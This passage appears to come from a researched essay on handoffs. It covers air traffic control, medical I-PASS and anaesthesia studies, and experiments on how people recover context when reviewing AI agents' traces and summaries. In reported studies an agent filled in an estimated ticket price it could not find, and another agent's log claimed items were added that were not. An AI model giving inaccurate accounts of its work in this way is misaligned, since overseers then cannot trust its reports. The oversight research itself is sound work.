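Early errors can outnumber late ones even if taking over is no more dangerous than any other part of the job, because not every stint lasts long enough to have a late error. Suppose controllers work 100,000 stints in a year, every stint lasts at least ten minutes, and the chance of an error in any ten minutes is always one in 10,000. We would expect ten errors in the first ten minutes of those stints. If only 10,000 stints are still going between 80 and 90 minutes, we would expect one error in that period.

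To correct for this, researchers need to know how many controllers were working at each point, including in stints without errors. Agreements between the FAA and its workforce kept those figures from both Lowry's team and Bailey and colleagues. Bailey later obtained them for six centres in 2006, covering 1,397,206 stints and 290 errors. The figures below cover some of the ten-minute periods, with the risk recalculated to one decimal place.

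| Minutes since signing on | Errors | Stints still under way at the start | Errors per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–10 | 52 | 1,397,206 | 3.7 |
| 10–20 | 43 | 1,263,945 | 3.4 |
| 20–30 | 50 | 1,158,270 | 4.3 |
| 40–50 | 25 | 874,583 | 2.9 |
| 60–70 | 26 | 510,628 | 5.1 |
| 80–90 | 6 | 257,452 | 2.3 |
| 110–120 | 4 | 66,204 | 6.0 |

The first ten minutes had the most errors but only an average risk. The risk was highest between 60 and 70 minutes and between 110 and 120, although the later peak is based on just four errors. Bailey suggests that tiredness might explain the rise after an hour, but says the data can't confirm it.

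Bailey also compared the risk in the first ten minutes with the risk in the next ten, and estimated that faulty takeovers might account for 14 of the 52 earliest errors. He called the result ambiguous because the risk rises again between 20 and 30 minutes for no known reason. The estimate is also probably too high, because it uses risks rounded to four and three per 100,000. The more exact figures of 3.7 and 3.4 give only four or five errors.

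The large number of early errors is weak evidence that controllers lose awareness when they take over. But an average level of risk in the first ten minutes doesn't prove that they are fully aware of the situation either, because the risk could rise briefly within that time. If it doubled for the first three minutes and then returned to normal, the ten-minute average would rise by only 30%, which is hard to distinguish from chance with about 50 errors. Incoming controllers may also start with lighter traffic, which would offset the risk from poor awareness.

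Better data could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could count errors and working controllers minute by minute, then compare newcomers with colleagues who had already been handling similar traffic in the same sector. They could also measure awareness by pausing a simulation at different times after a takeover and asking controllers where the aircraft are and what they will do next. If the answers improve over the first few minutes, the newcomers lacked awareness at the start, even if hardly any of them made an error.

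### How long it takes to get the picture

NATS studied real handovers at its London centre in 1999, using interviews, video and observation. Fassert and Bezzina report that the average handover took 25 seconds and followed no formal process. Controllers thought they needed about two minutes to build a mental picture of the traffic. The video analysis put the average for senior controllers at 3.26 minutes, so they seem to have felt ready more than a minute before they were. However, the analysts had to infer what the controllers knew from how they behaved on video.

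NATS then spent four months testing a checklist called PRAWNS, a mnemonic for items such as air pressure, runways, weather and non-standard information. The average handover lengthened to 45 seconds. Newcomers asked more questions, and controllers handed over fewer incomplete plans. The number of serious incidents linked to handovers also fell, although Fassert and Bezzina note that a proper analysis would need data from a longer period. Trainees found the checklist particularly helpful, while experienced controllers were more divided.

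A checklist helps only if controllers use it. In a Canadian incident that Fassert and Bezzina recount, a controller who needed an immediate break gave a short briefing to a colleague called back early from his own break. The departing controller didn't mention that two aircraft were in conflict. The position had a checklist with an item for such conflicts, but neither man looked at it.

Driving simulators give researchers more control over when a person takes the wheel and what the road looks like at that moment. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues had a simulated car drive itself and then hand control back, either at regular intervals or after the driver had been looking away from the road. In both cases, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. After about ten seconds, though, their steering was steadier if the handovers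 came at regular intervals.

Drivers in such studies take over from a machine, as a reviewer of an agent's work does. But keeping a car in its lane requires knowing much less about the situation than managing a sector or judging a change to a billing program, so neither 40 seconds nor three minutes is a reliable estimate of the time a reviewer needs.

### From the radar screen to the review

Controllers have to act while they are still working out what the traffic is doing, whereas the engineer can usually wait. If the agent has finished and its change isn't live, she can leave it unapproved until the next morning without affecting the invoices. She therefore has much more time than a controller to recover lost context, but nothing as urgent as two converging aircraft forces her to do it.

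The controller taking over can also question a colleague who knows the sector and stays briefly to see how the takeover is going. The engineer can question the agent, but she has to judge whether its answers are right. If the agent never had information about the café chain, its answers won't alert her to it, however many questions she asks about the tests. Usually no one watches the start of her review to see whether she has missed something.

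A reviewer seems just as likely to take the shortcut in the FAA's flowchart. An engineer who has approved dozens of billing fixes may glance at this one, feel that it looks like the others and never work out what the agent was trying to do. She might also assume, as the French controller did with his old friend, that the agent has dealt with the obvious problem. A fuller summary may not prevent this, since some controllers in Bailey and colleagues' cases had the information and didn't use it.

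The exposure problem applies to reviews as well. Suppose a team finds 50 defects that reviewers missed, 40 after absences of less than an hour and ten after longer ones. Most of the misses followed short absences, but the rate could still be higher after long ones. If 900 reviews followed short absences and only 100 followed long ones, reviewers missed about 4.4 defects per 100 reviews after a short absence and ten per 100 after a long one. To see this, the team would need a record of every review, including those that found no problems, and would have to allow for the amount of work in each. Even then, the count of missed defects would be less reliable than the FAA's count of errors. Software at the centres Bailey studied automatically alerts managers when aircraft come too close, but a silent defect is counted only if somebody finds it.

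## What gets lost in medical handoffs

A doctor taking over a ward for the night may never have met the patients, and no screen shows why the day team chose one drug over another. She is much like the colleague who takes over the billing fix when the engineer's meetings run late. An air traffic controller taking over a sector can at least see every aircraft on the radar.

*What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* defines a medical handoff as including both an exchange of information and a transfer of control or responsibility. The recipient becomes fully responsible even if some of the information is missing. Similarly, if the engineer's colleague approves the agent's change, he is responsible for the café chain's missing bill even if nobody told him about the chain.

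### What doctors pass on and leave out

Interns (doctors in their first year after medical school) finishing an overnight shift at Comer Children's Hospital in Chicago spent 10 to 15 minutes in total briefing the doctor who relieved them, according to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010). Doctors pass on facts, such as a diagnosis, and tasks, such as checking a test result. They also give if-then advice, called anticipatory guidance, such as to take a blood sample if the fever comes back. Many of these items have a reason behind them, which the incoming doctor may need more than the item itself. If a child starts vomiting at 3 a.m., a doctor who knows that the child is on a drug but not why can't tell whether it is safe to stop it.

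The outgoing doctor knows far more than she can explain in a few minutes, and which parts will matter depends on events that haven't happened yet. She also has to guess what the doctor taking over already knows. Similarly, the engineer might not mention the café chain to her colleague because she assumes everyone in billing has heard of it.

Saying more doesn't reliably improve a handoff. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, experts judged more than 60% of what doctors said in their unprompted handoffs to be unnecessary, while almost half of the essential information was missing. These figures depend on what a panel agreed was essential, and a single expert's view can be quite different. The sender and receiver may also disagree about what is essential. Nurses in *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* often described receiving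 details they found irrelevant or unintelligible. When they gave handoffs, they often saw little value in the topics the other person asked about.

### What interns thought they had conveyed

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, measured this gap at the Chicago hospital. They asked outgoing interns to predict what information about each patient the incoming intern would name as most important, and why. Then they asked the incoming interns. Everyone could look at the written handoff while answering, so poor memory can't explain all the mismatches. The incoming interns also rated the handoffs, and the outgoing interns guessed those ratings.

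The researchers completed 52 interviews, 59% of those possible, covering 72 patients. In 60% of cases, the outgoing intern believed they had conveyed the most important piece of information but had not. The interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items. Yet they rated the handoffs highly. UChicago Medicine describes the conditions as good, with a dedicated room and supervision by more experienced doctors.

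Some of the incoming interns may have heard the information but thought something else was more important. That is less alarming than missing it, since an intern who has heard about an allergy may still remember it when a nurse brings the drug. The figures also cover only what interns understood, not what happened to the patients. Even so, the outgoing interns were wrong about what their colleagues would treat as important, and they didn't know it. Chang and colleagues point to theories from the psychology of communication that speakers rely too much on their own point of view and overestimate how much listeners understand.

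Interns successfully communicated tasks 65% of the time and if-then guidance 69% of the time, compared with 38% for plain knowledge. The engineer's colleague could easily hear a piece of plain knowledge, such as "The café chain has two branches," without seeing why it matters. "If a customer places two equal orders on one day, make sure both get a bill" gives him something to check. Rewording a fact this way may not bring the full improvement, because the interns' tasks may have been easier to grasp than their facts.

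### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS is a format for medical handoffs, with its own training programme. According to Harvard Medical School, the paediatricians Amy Starmer and Christopher Landrigan created it after noticing that trainee doctors learned structured formats for taking a patient's history and presenting a case but had almost none for the change of shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver.

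Illness severity indicates how worried the incoming doctor should be. The equivalent for someone reviewing an agent's work is a judgment of how much damage the change could do, which gives a rough idea of the open risks. A reviewer with five finished jobs waiting could use it to decide which to read first.

The patient summary covers who the patient is, what brought them in and what has happened since. A similar summary of AI work would tell the reviewer the goal, the current state and the decisions made, which is most of the context they need. An action list would add to the description of the current state by listing unfinished work, such as test invoices that someone still has to delete.

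In the "situation awareness and contingency plans" section, the sender describes what might still go wrong and what to do about it, ideally as if-then statements, so the reader has less to anticipate alone.

In the synthesis, the receiver repeats the main points in their own words and the sender corrects any mistakes. This can reveal whether the receiver understood the other four parts, though it adds no new context. Doctors rarely do this unprompted. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, all participants asked questions about the handoff they received, but only one summarised it, and for only one case.

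I-PASS has no separate heading for reasons, even though the Chicago interns disagreed about the reasons for most items. A doctor can include reasons in the summary, but she can also fill in every heading without giving any. The lack of a heading for reasons matters more in an agent's report because the agent made most of the execution decisions, and the reviewer may not be able to judge them without knowing the reasons.

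### Hospitals before and after I-PASS

Starmer, Landrigan and colleagues introduced I-PASS at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada and reported the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). Each hospital counted errors on a children's ward for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then counted again for six months at the same time of year.

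Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning errors that harmed a patient, fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, about one fewer for every 70 admissions. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before, so the doctors conveyed more of the key information in almost the same time.

Besides introducing the five headings, the programme gave trainee doctors a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play. Senior doctors watched them hand over and gave feedback, and the hospitals put up posters and built the format into their software. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the headings alone.

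The study also had no control group of hospitals that counted errors over the same months without introducing I-PASS. The researchers compared each hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have contributed to the drop in errors. If a hospital hired more nurses that year, for example, the comparison could not separate their effect from the programme's.

Several other explanations fit the results poorly. The study counted incidents in the same months of both periods, which rules out a seasonal pattern, such as the yearly arrival of new doctors. The hospitals started in three waves, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain the significant drops at six of the nine. Harm that nobody could have prevented barely changed (3.0 and 2.8 events per 100 admissions), which suggests that the patients weren't simply healthier in the second period. The doctors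 who classified the incidents didn't know which period each one came from.

A steady improvement that had already begun is harder to rule out. The midpoints of the two counts were a year apart, so if errors had already been falling by 23% a year, the hospitals would have seen the same result without I-PASS. That would be a remarkably fast decline, so I-PASS probably caused at least part of the drop. Researchers could find out how much by randomly choosing which hospitals start first and using the others as a control group until they start.

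*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports on the programme's use in 32 hospitals, including adult wards, with outside coaches but less financial support. Senior doctors who observed handoffs found that the share that usually or always covered all five parts rose from 20% to 66% for spoken handoffs and from 10% to 74% for written ones. The share of receivers' summaries they rated very good or excellent rose from 31% to 83%, so doctors can learn to summarise what they are told if someone insists on it.

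The evidence about harm is weaker in this study than in the nine-hospital one. Trainee doctors reported how many patients a poor handoff had harmed during their latest stint on the ward. Major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per doctor per year and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3. Again the study had no control group, and this time the people reporting harm had received the training and knew it was supposed to work. About 41% of the surveys went unanswered. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that provides I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no involvement in the company.

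Better handoffs don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine quality measures were still better 18 months after the I-PASS training. But it found no statistically significant change in readmissions or in complications such as urinary tract infections. Many things besides handoffs affect those outcomes, so a study could easily miss a small benefit.

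### Operations with and without a handoff

The I-PASS studies compare one way of handing off with another, so they can't show whether patients would be safer with no handoff. Surgery can be used to study that question, because in some operations the same anaesthetist stays throughout, while in others a second one takes over partway.

*Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 14 such studies. The largest covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario, 5,941 of whom had a complete change of anaesthetist. Within 30 days, 44% of the patients with a handoff died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

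The operations in those two groups differed, however. Those with a handoff lasted 321 minutes on average, compared with 199 for the rest, and 42% were urgent, compared with 27%. A long, difficult operation is more likely to outlast an anaesthetist's shift and more likely to end badly. The researchers therefore weighted the records to make the groups similar in length of surgery, urgency, age, existing illnesses and several other factors. This cut the gap from 14 percentage points to 6.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 9.1.

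*Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality* (Meersch, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) reports HandiCAP, a trial that randomly assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients at 12 German centres to have a handoff or not during operations expected to last at least two hours. Of those who completed the trial, 30% of patients with a handoff died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication within 30 days, compared with 33% of those without one. The difference was 2.5 points in favour of handoffs, with a confidence interval from 6.8 points fewer bad outcomes to 1.9 points more.

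The trial's result is therefore compatible with a small harm but not with one as large as in the Ontario study, whose interval starts at 4.5 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Unrecorded differences between patients probably explain part of the discrepancy. The Ontario researchers could adjust for the length of an operation but not for unexpected trouble during it, which could both delay the finish and injure the patient. Random assignment avoids this problem by spreading such operations evenly between the groups, on average. Other observational studies also conflict with the Ontario one. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* describes earlier research on more than 140,000 operations at an American hospital, which found no link after adjusting for the length and complexity of surgery and the patients' other illnesses.

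The handoffs themselves may also have been safer in Germany. HandiCAP left out operations at night and on weekends, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of Meersch's talk. The hospitals had no standard handoff procedure, but the researchers told the anaesthetists what information to pass on, without specifying how. Each operation also had a supervising anaesthetist, who covered three or four rooms and may have kept some of the context when the anaesthetist in the room changed. According to a conference report by ESAIC, a European society for anaesthesia and intensive care, the supervisors knew which patients were in the trial, so they may have watched some handoffs more closely than usual.

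A handoff can also replace a tired anaesthetist with a fresh one. The trial measured the overall effect, so a benefit from rest could have cancelled out harm from lost information. Handoffs on nights and weekends, when tiredness may matter more, could therefore have better or worse effects than those in the trial.

Zou and colleagues pooled eight studies and estimated that handoffs raise the risk of death or complications by 44%. This seems to support the Ontario result, but 44% is far too high for an average of the studies' adjusted results. In the review's own table, six of the eight studies found that the risk with a handoff was between about 0.9 and 1.1 times the risk without one. Zou and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not establish cause and effect.

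The claim that handoffs themselves harm patients therefore has little support, at least for supervised daytime surgery. Chang and colleagues' finding can still be true, because lost information does no harm if the newcomer recovers it in time. An anaesthetist who missed something in the briefing can look at the monitors or ask the surgeon. The engineer's colleague could notice something the engineer missed in the billing fix, but he has no equivalent of the monitors to show him the café chain, and he doesn't know to ask about it.

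### An agent's report under the I-PASS headings

All these results come from handoffs between people, so it is an inference that I-PASS would also work for an agent's report. Its headings would also need some adapting, as they do within medicine. Harvard Medical School gives the example of different patient summaries for intensive care nurses and orthopaedic surgeons.

In the billing case, the agent originally reported only that it had fixed the duplicates and that all tests passed. Here is that report rewritten under the five headings, with a few details added to complete the example.

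| I-PASS heading | Rewritten report |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | High risk, because this change decides which invoices customers receive. It is not live yet. |
| Patient summary | The request was to stop sending some customers the same invoice twice. The program now treats two invoices to one customer for the same amount within 24 hours as duplicates and drops the later one. The agent chose the 24-hour limit because both reported duplicates arrived within a day. All tests pass, but none covers a customer with two equal orders. |
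| Action list | Accept or change the 24-hour rule. Delete four test invoices from the database. Approve the release. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | The rule ignores order numbers. If a customer places two equal orders within 24 hours, the second will go unbilled. If any customer does this, ask for a different rule before release. If someone reports a missing bill after release, turn the rule off and send the dropped invoices. |
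| Synthesis by receiver | Before approving, write down what the rule does and name any customer it could affect. |

The report doesn't mention the café chain, because the agent had no information about it. But the line about two equal orders is much more likely to remind the engineer of it than "all tests pass". In her read-back she might write that the program drops the second of two equal invoices within a day, so the café chain would get one bill for its two Monday orders. She would then ask for a different rule.

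The read-back could also expose a misunderstanding that a click on "approve" would not reveal. If she wrote that the program drops invoices with the same order number, the agent could compare her description with the code and point out the mistake before she approved the change.

The agent can write such a report only if it recognises the weakness in its own rule. If it has overlooked the problem of equal orders, it may rate the change as low risk and list only harmless contingencies. The neat headings could then make the engineer more confident than the original message did, and she might skip the details because of the low rating.

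The rewritten report also contains facts missing from the original, including the 24-hour rule. If reviewers did better with the rewritten report, the reason might be the extra facts rather than the headings. A fair test would give two groups of reviewers the same facts, one in ordinary paragraphs and the other under the headings, then count how many in each group noticed the missing bill. A third group could get the headings without having to write a read-back, since the read-back takes reviewers the most effort.

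The read-back would help the colleague less than the engineer. He has never heard of the café chain, so he could describe the rule perfectly and still approve the change, and the agent would find nothing to correct. He needs a second handoff, from the engineer. She is more likely to get the point across with an instruction not to approve the change if the new rule could drop one of the café chain's two Monday invoices.

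## Logs, summaries and other aids for returning to an agent's work

The I-PASS version of the billing report would help the engineer only if the agent noticed the weakness in its rule. Software can also record what the agent does, so she can compare the report with what happened. But that record is long, and several research teams have studied how to present such records to someone who has been away.

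### Three problems on returning

Hapuarachchi and Edwards separate three problems that are easy to confuse. Execution continuity means keeping the agent running after its user closes the window. Workspace recognition means finding the right piece of work again. Context recovery means working out the goal, what has changed and what to do next.

The engineer could solve the first problem with tmux, a program that keeps command-line sessions alive in the background. If she has six agents running, she could find the billing fix in a list of sensibly named sessions, but she would still need another way to learn about the 24-hour rule.

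Hapuarachchi and Edwards' tool, Omo, gives each project a fixed place, either a room in Minecraft or a room with desks inside a code editor. Screens in the room show the agents' live sessions. Hapuarachchi and Edwards hope that a familiar place will act as a memory cue and bring back what the person meant to do. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed, since walking through a doorway can make people forget things, and in one experiment going back to the original room did not restore the memory. A place also can't remind people of what an agent did while they were away, so Omo links each desk in the code editor to the agent's changes.

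The planned experiment would have the same people use three interfaces: a list of well-named sessions, a fixed two-dimensional layout and an Omo room. All three would lead to the same sessions, instructions and code changes, so any difference in the results should come from the arrangement. The flat layout matters because people in an earlier study of document management preferred a three-dimensional display but were no faster with it.

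Returning to the work quickly will count only if the participant also understands the goal and what has changed, and chooses a suitable next instruction. The researchers will record unsafe instructions separately. So far, Hapuarachchi and Edwards have no evidence that Omo helps anyone other than themselves.

### Errors that people miss in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of context recovery. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some agent experience. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

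In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the attempts that finished, one of nine was wrong for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of twelve for the aquarium.

In the aquarium task, the agent's most common fault was estimating the price of a child's ticket when it couldn't find it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The trace contained the evidence, but it was so long and repetitive that people struggled to use it. One participant said it was hard to go back if they didn't check immediately.

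Reading the whole log would not always have helped. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the cart contained only two, and nothing in the log's text revealed the error.

Reading everything an agent writes is also becoming less realistic. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that coding agents produce about 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while an adult reads about five. At those speeds, an hour of continuous output would take more than six hours to read.

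### Three kinds of summary

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's steps as boxes and arrows. The citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, then the assumptions the agent had made. Participants imagined they were returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was right. They could open the full trace at any time.

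| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of all answers | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The specification had the best results, but these percentages are based on few cases. People correctly judged 15 of 23 wrong answers with the specification and 9 of 23 with the flowchart. Each kind of summary was also tested on different tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones.

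The participants' comments suggest a reason the flowchart might do worse. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the billing case, a flowchart might show that the agent read the complaint, wrote a rule for finding duplicates, ran the tests and saw them pass. Every step is sensible, but the flowchart would leave out the details of the rule, which contain the fault.

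With the specification, some participants felt cut off from what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. This may help explain why the specification took longest and perhaps why it did best, since opening the trace gives people another chance to find the error.

### A checklist linked to the trace

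The third study tested an interface that put the specification and the full trace on one screen. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

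Participants were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace, or 37 and 35 judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, which accounts for the whole difference. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one is no improvement for a team worried about silent defects.

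Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary:

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the ordinary trace) / s

Here s is the standard deviation combined across the two conditions, and J is a number slightly below one that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the gap. When people missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.82 with the new interface and 3.64 with the ordinary trace. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, and the correction lowers this to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

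| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A result can have a large g and still be uncertain. The interval for the time people took to find an error includes zero, so there may be no gain in speed. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is based on 11 missed errors with each interface. The calculation treats these errors as independent, even though one person could have missed two of them. The accuracy result is just as uncertain, because its interval includes both a large benefit and a moderate harm.

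The rise in confidence is still worrying because it occurred when people accepted wrong answers. With the ordinary trace, people's average confidence was 5.0 when they accepted a correct answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so low confidence was a useful sign that an answer might be wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 for correct answers and 4.8 for wrong ones. If a larger study found the same pattern, reviewers using such an interface could no longer rely on their own doubts to decide which approvals to check again.

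Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. They prepared the checklists from the agent's account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met still got a tick. Software that builds a checklist from the trace could easily make the same mistake. A green tick next to "no duplicate invoices" would then reassure the engineer for the same bad reason as "all tests pass".

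The participants in the last two studies had not written the requests or spent any time away. They only imagined returning, so they had no earlier knowledge of the task to forget or recover. They were more like the colleague who takes over the billing fix than like the engineer.

### Keeping track of several agents

Someone who runs several agents also has to notice which of them needs attention. The ParallelPilot study by Long and colleagues tested a tool for this with 16 developers at one company. Before the study, 15 of them said they had difficulty reconstructing their agents' decisions.

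ParallelPilot first helps the developer divide the work so that two agents don't edit the same file at once. It then logs each session at three lengths: the raw record, a medium-length account of changes and decisions, and a brief status summary. A dashboard shows which agents are running, have finished or are waiting for an answer.

Each developer worked on two sets of six small programming tasks, one with ParallelPilot and one with only an ordinary coding assistant, for up to 20 minutes each. With ParallelPilot they finished 5.7 tasks on average instead of 4.2, and completed 63% more tasks per minute. They also rated their awareness higher on a seven-point scale, at 6.2 instead of 3.6 for noticing when an agent had finished or needed them, and 6.1 instead of 3.4 for having a clear picture of overall progress.

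Participants' sense of control rose from 3.9 to 4.3, and their rating of how well they had redirected the agents rose from 3.9 to 4.1. Neither change was statistically significant. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary setup. A study of 16 people could miss a modest improvement, but these results contrast sharply with the awareness ratings.

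The contrast makes sense because the engineer needs only perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, to see on a dashboard that the billing agent has finished. To correct the 24-hour rule, she also has to understand it and foresee its effects, so she needs the code and the reasons behind it.

Some developers also saw a drawback to the tool. Two said that in their usual setup, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing every time they switched sessions, which refreshed their memory of it. Another described using ParallelPilot as "giving up my internal representation". These are only interview comments, but they fit the memory-for-goals model.

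The 63% figure measures finished work, some of which may have had defects. The researchers checked that each task reported as complete matched a real change in the code, but they didn't require the developers to review or merge anything, or measure how accurately the developers could judge the work. Twenty minutes also gives people little time to forget. Because the developers received the planning tool, logs and dashboard together, the study can't show how much the logs helped. The developers rated the logs 5.1 out of 7 for usefulness, below the planning tool at 6.6 and the dashboard at 6.9.

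### Staying with the agent during short waits

Another way to limit lost context is to give people a reason to stay while the agent works. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied waits of a few minutes or less in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. They interviewed 12 people who used agents daily and found that such waits were hard to predict. People who stayed often felt they were wasting time, and those who switched tasks lost focus.

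The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's. It reads the agent's work in progress and answers questions about it but cannot change the work. Below the chat, it lists decisions the agent made without instructions from the user, along with ideas the user may want to explore.

Sixteen people made short videos or small web tools, once with Sidecar and once without. The researchers recorded 119 waits, typically a little over a minute long. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. With Sidecar, they felt less distracted and more involved in the agent's work, but their median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7.

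Six participants used Sidecar to discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One person building a game could see what kind of game the agent was making and intervene, whereas without Sidecar they didn't understand this until the finished game appeared. Pu and colleagues did not measure whether the finished work was better. Five participants said novelty was part of the appeal.

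Sidecar's list of unstated decisions could be just as useful to the engineer when she returns from her meetings as it would be if she had stayed at her desk for the hour. She would learn from an entry, for example, that the agent had chosen a 24-hour limit, a decision she had no part in.

The entries have to suit the person reading them. One designer with no coding background wanted to know why the agent had picked a particular font, but the entries she saw were about an algorithm she had been happy to leave to it. The engineer probably doesn't care how the program sorts invoices, but she needs to know what it counts as a duplicate.

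### Replays and change logs on moving displays

Long before AI agents, researchers were testing aids for people who had missed some of the events they were monitoring. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) had 35 people watch about 50 simulated aircraft on a map and report important changes, such as a sudden drop in altitude. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute session, for 30 seconds or two minutes at a time, while the aircraft kept moving.

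One group had no aid. A second could replay the missed period at 20 times normal speed, and a third had a replay that also marked each change with a red triangle. The fourth group had no replay, but triangles stayed on the changed aircraft until someone reported the change. The fifth had a log that listed each change with its time and a short description, and clicking an entry highlighted the aircraft on the map.

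The log worked best. People who used it missed no changes and responded 57% faster than those without an aid. They took 10 seconds to report each change that happened while the screen was blank, compared with 23 seconds for people with no aid and 32 for people with the plain replay. The replay took up time, and viewers still had to spot the changes for themselves.

People liked the plain replay anyway. They used it more than 30 times per session, although there were only five interruptions, and as often in the last session as in the first. A reviewer who scrolls through an agent's screenshots in order may also wrongly feel that they are catching up.

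People given permanent triangles missed few changes but made more mistakes about what had changed than any other group, because a triangle showed only which aircraft to look at. A bare list of changed files would leave the engineer with the same problem.

St. John and colleagues had decided beforehand which kinds of change mattered, and the program detected exactly those for the log. Developers of software for reviewing agents can't count on knowing this in advance. A list of changed lines of code can be just as complete as the log, but it doesn't mark the 24-hour rule as more important than a renamed variable.

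Even a well-made log can do harm. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, gave 62 students a similar naval simulation with more tasks. Besides watching the radar, they had to classify each aircraft, judge how soon hostile ones would arrive and fire missiles at them. Some students had a table of recent changes, some a timeline and some no aid.

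Both aids had improved people's situation awareness in earlier work with the same simulation. In this study, students with either aid took longer to resume after interruptions and defended the ship less well than students with neither. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest, based on the students' eye movements, that the extra display added to their workload and narrowed their attention. The change log in the 2005 experiment helped people whose only job was to spot changes, but these students also had to decide what to do about them.

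This conflict matters less for someone reviewing finished work, who usually has time to read a log. Someone supervising five active agents is closer to the students' situation and may do better with a very short display.

A smaller experiment gives some guidance on what to leave out. Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had nine students supervise four simulated drones and leave the room six times, for about two minutes each time. Some had a timeline with an icon for each event. One version let them jump to an event, and the other let them replay a period at ten times normal speed. Students with either version reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for students without a timeline. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. Several students found the timeline cluttered, and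 they mostly used the icons for targets and threats when choosing what to do next. Scott and colleagues therefore advise showing only events that bear on the person's goals.

### What a returning reviewer should see

A full trace is too long to read, but a summary can leave out the faulty step. A longer summary is less likely to omit that step but takes more time to read. A better approach is a short page organised around what the reviewer has to judge, with each entry linked to the supporting detail. Such a page for the billing fix might look like the following example, which includes one or two invented details.

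| What to show | In the billing case | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Stop sending some customers the same invoice twice; two customers complained | The engineer's own message, word for word |
| Changes since the last review | A new rule drops some invoices; the database contains four test invoices; nothing is live | Records of the code and database |
| Assumptions | Two invoices to one customer for the same amount within 24 hours are duplicates | The agent, or a second program that reads its trace |
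| Sought and not found | A written company definition of a duplicate invoice | The agent's searches |
| Links to evidence | The lines containing the rule, the two complaints and the test results | The original files |

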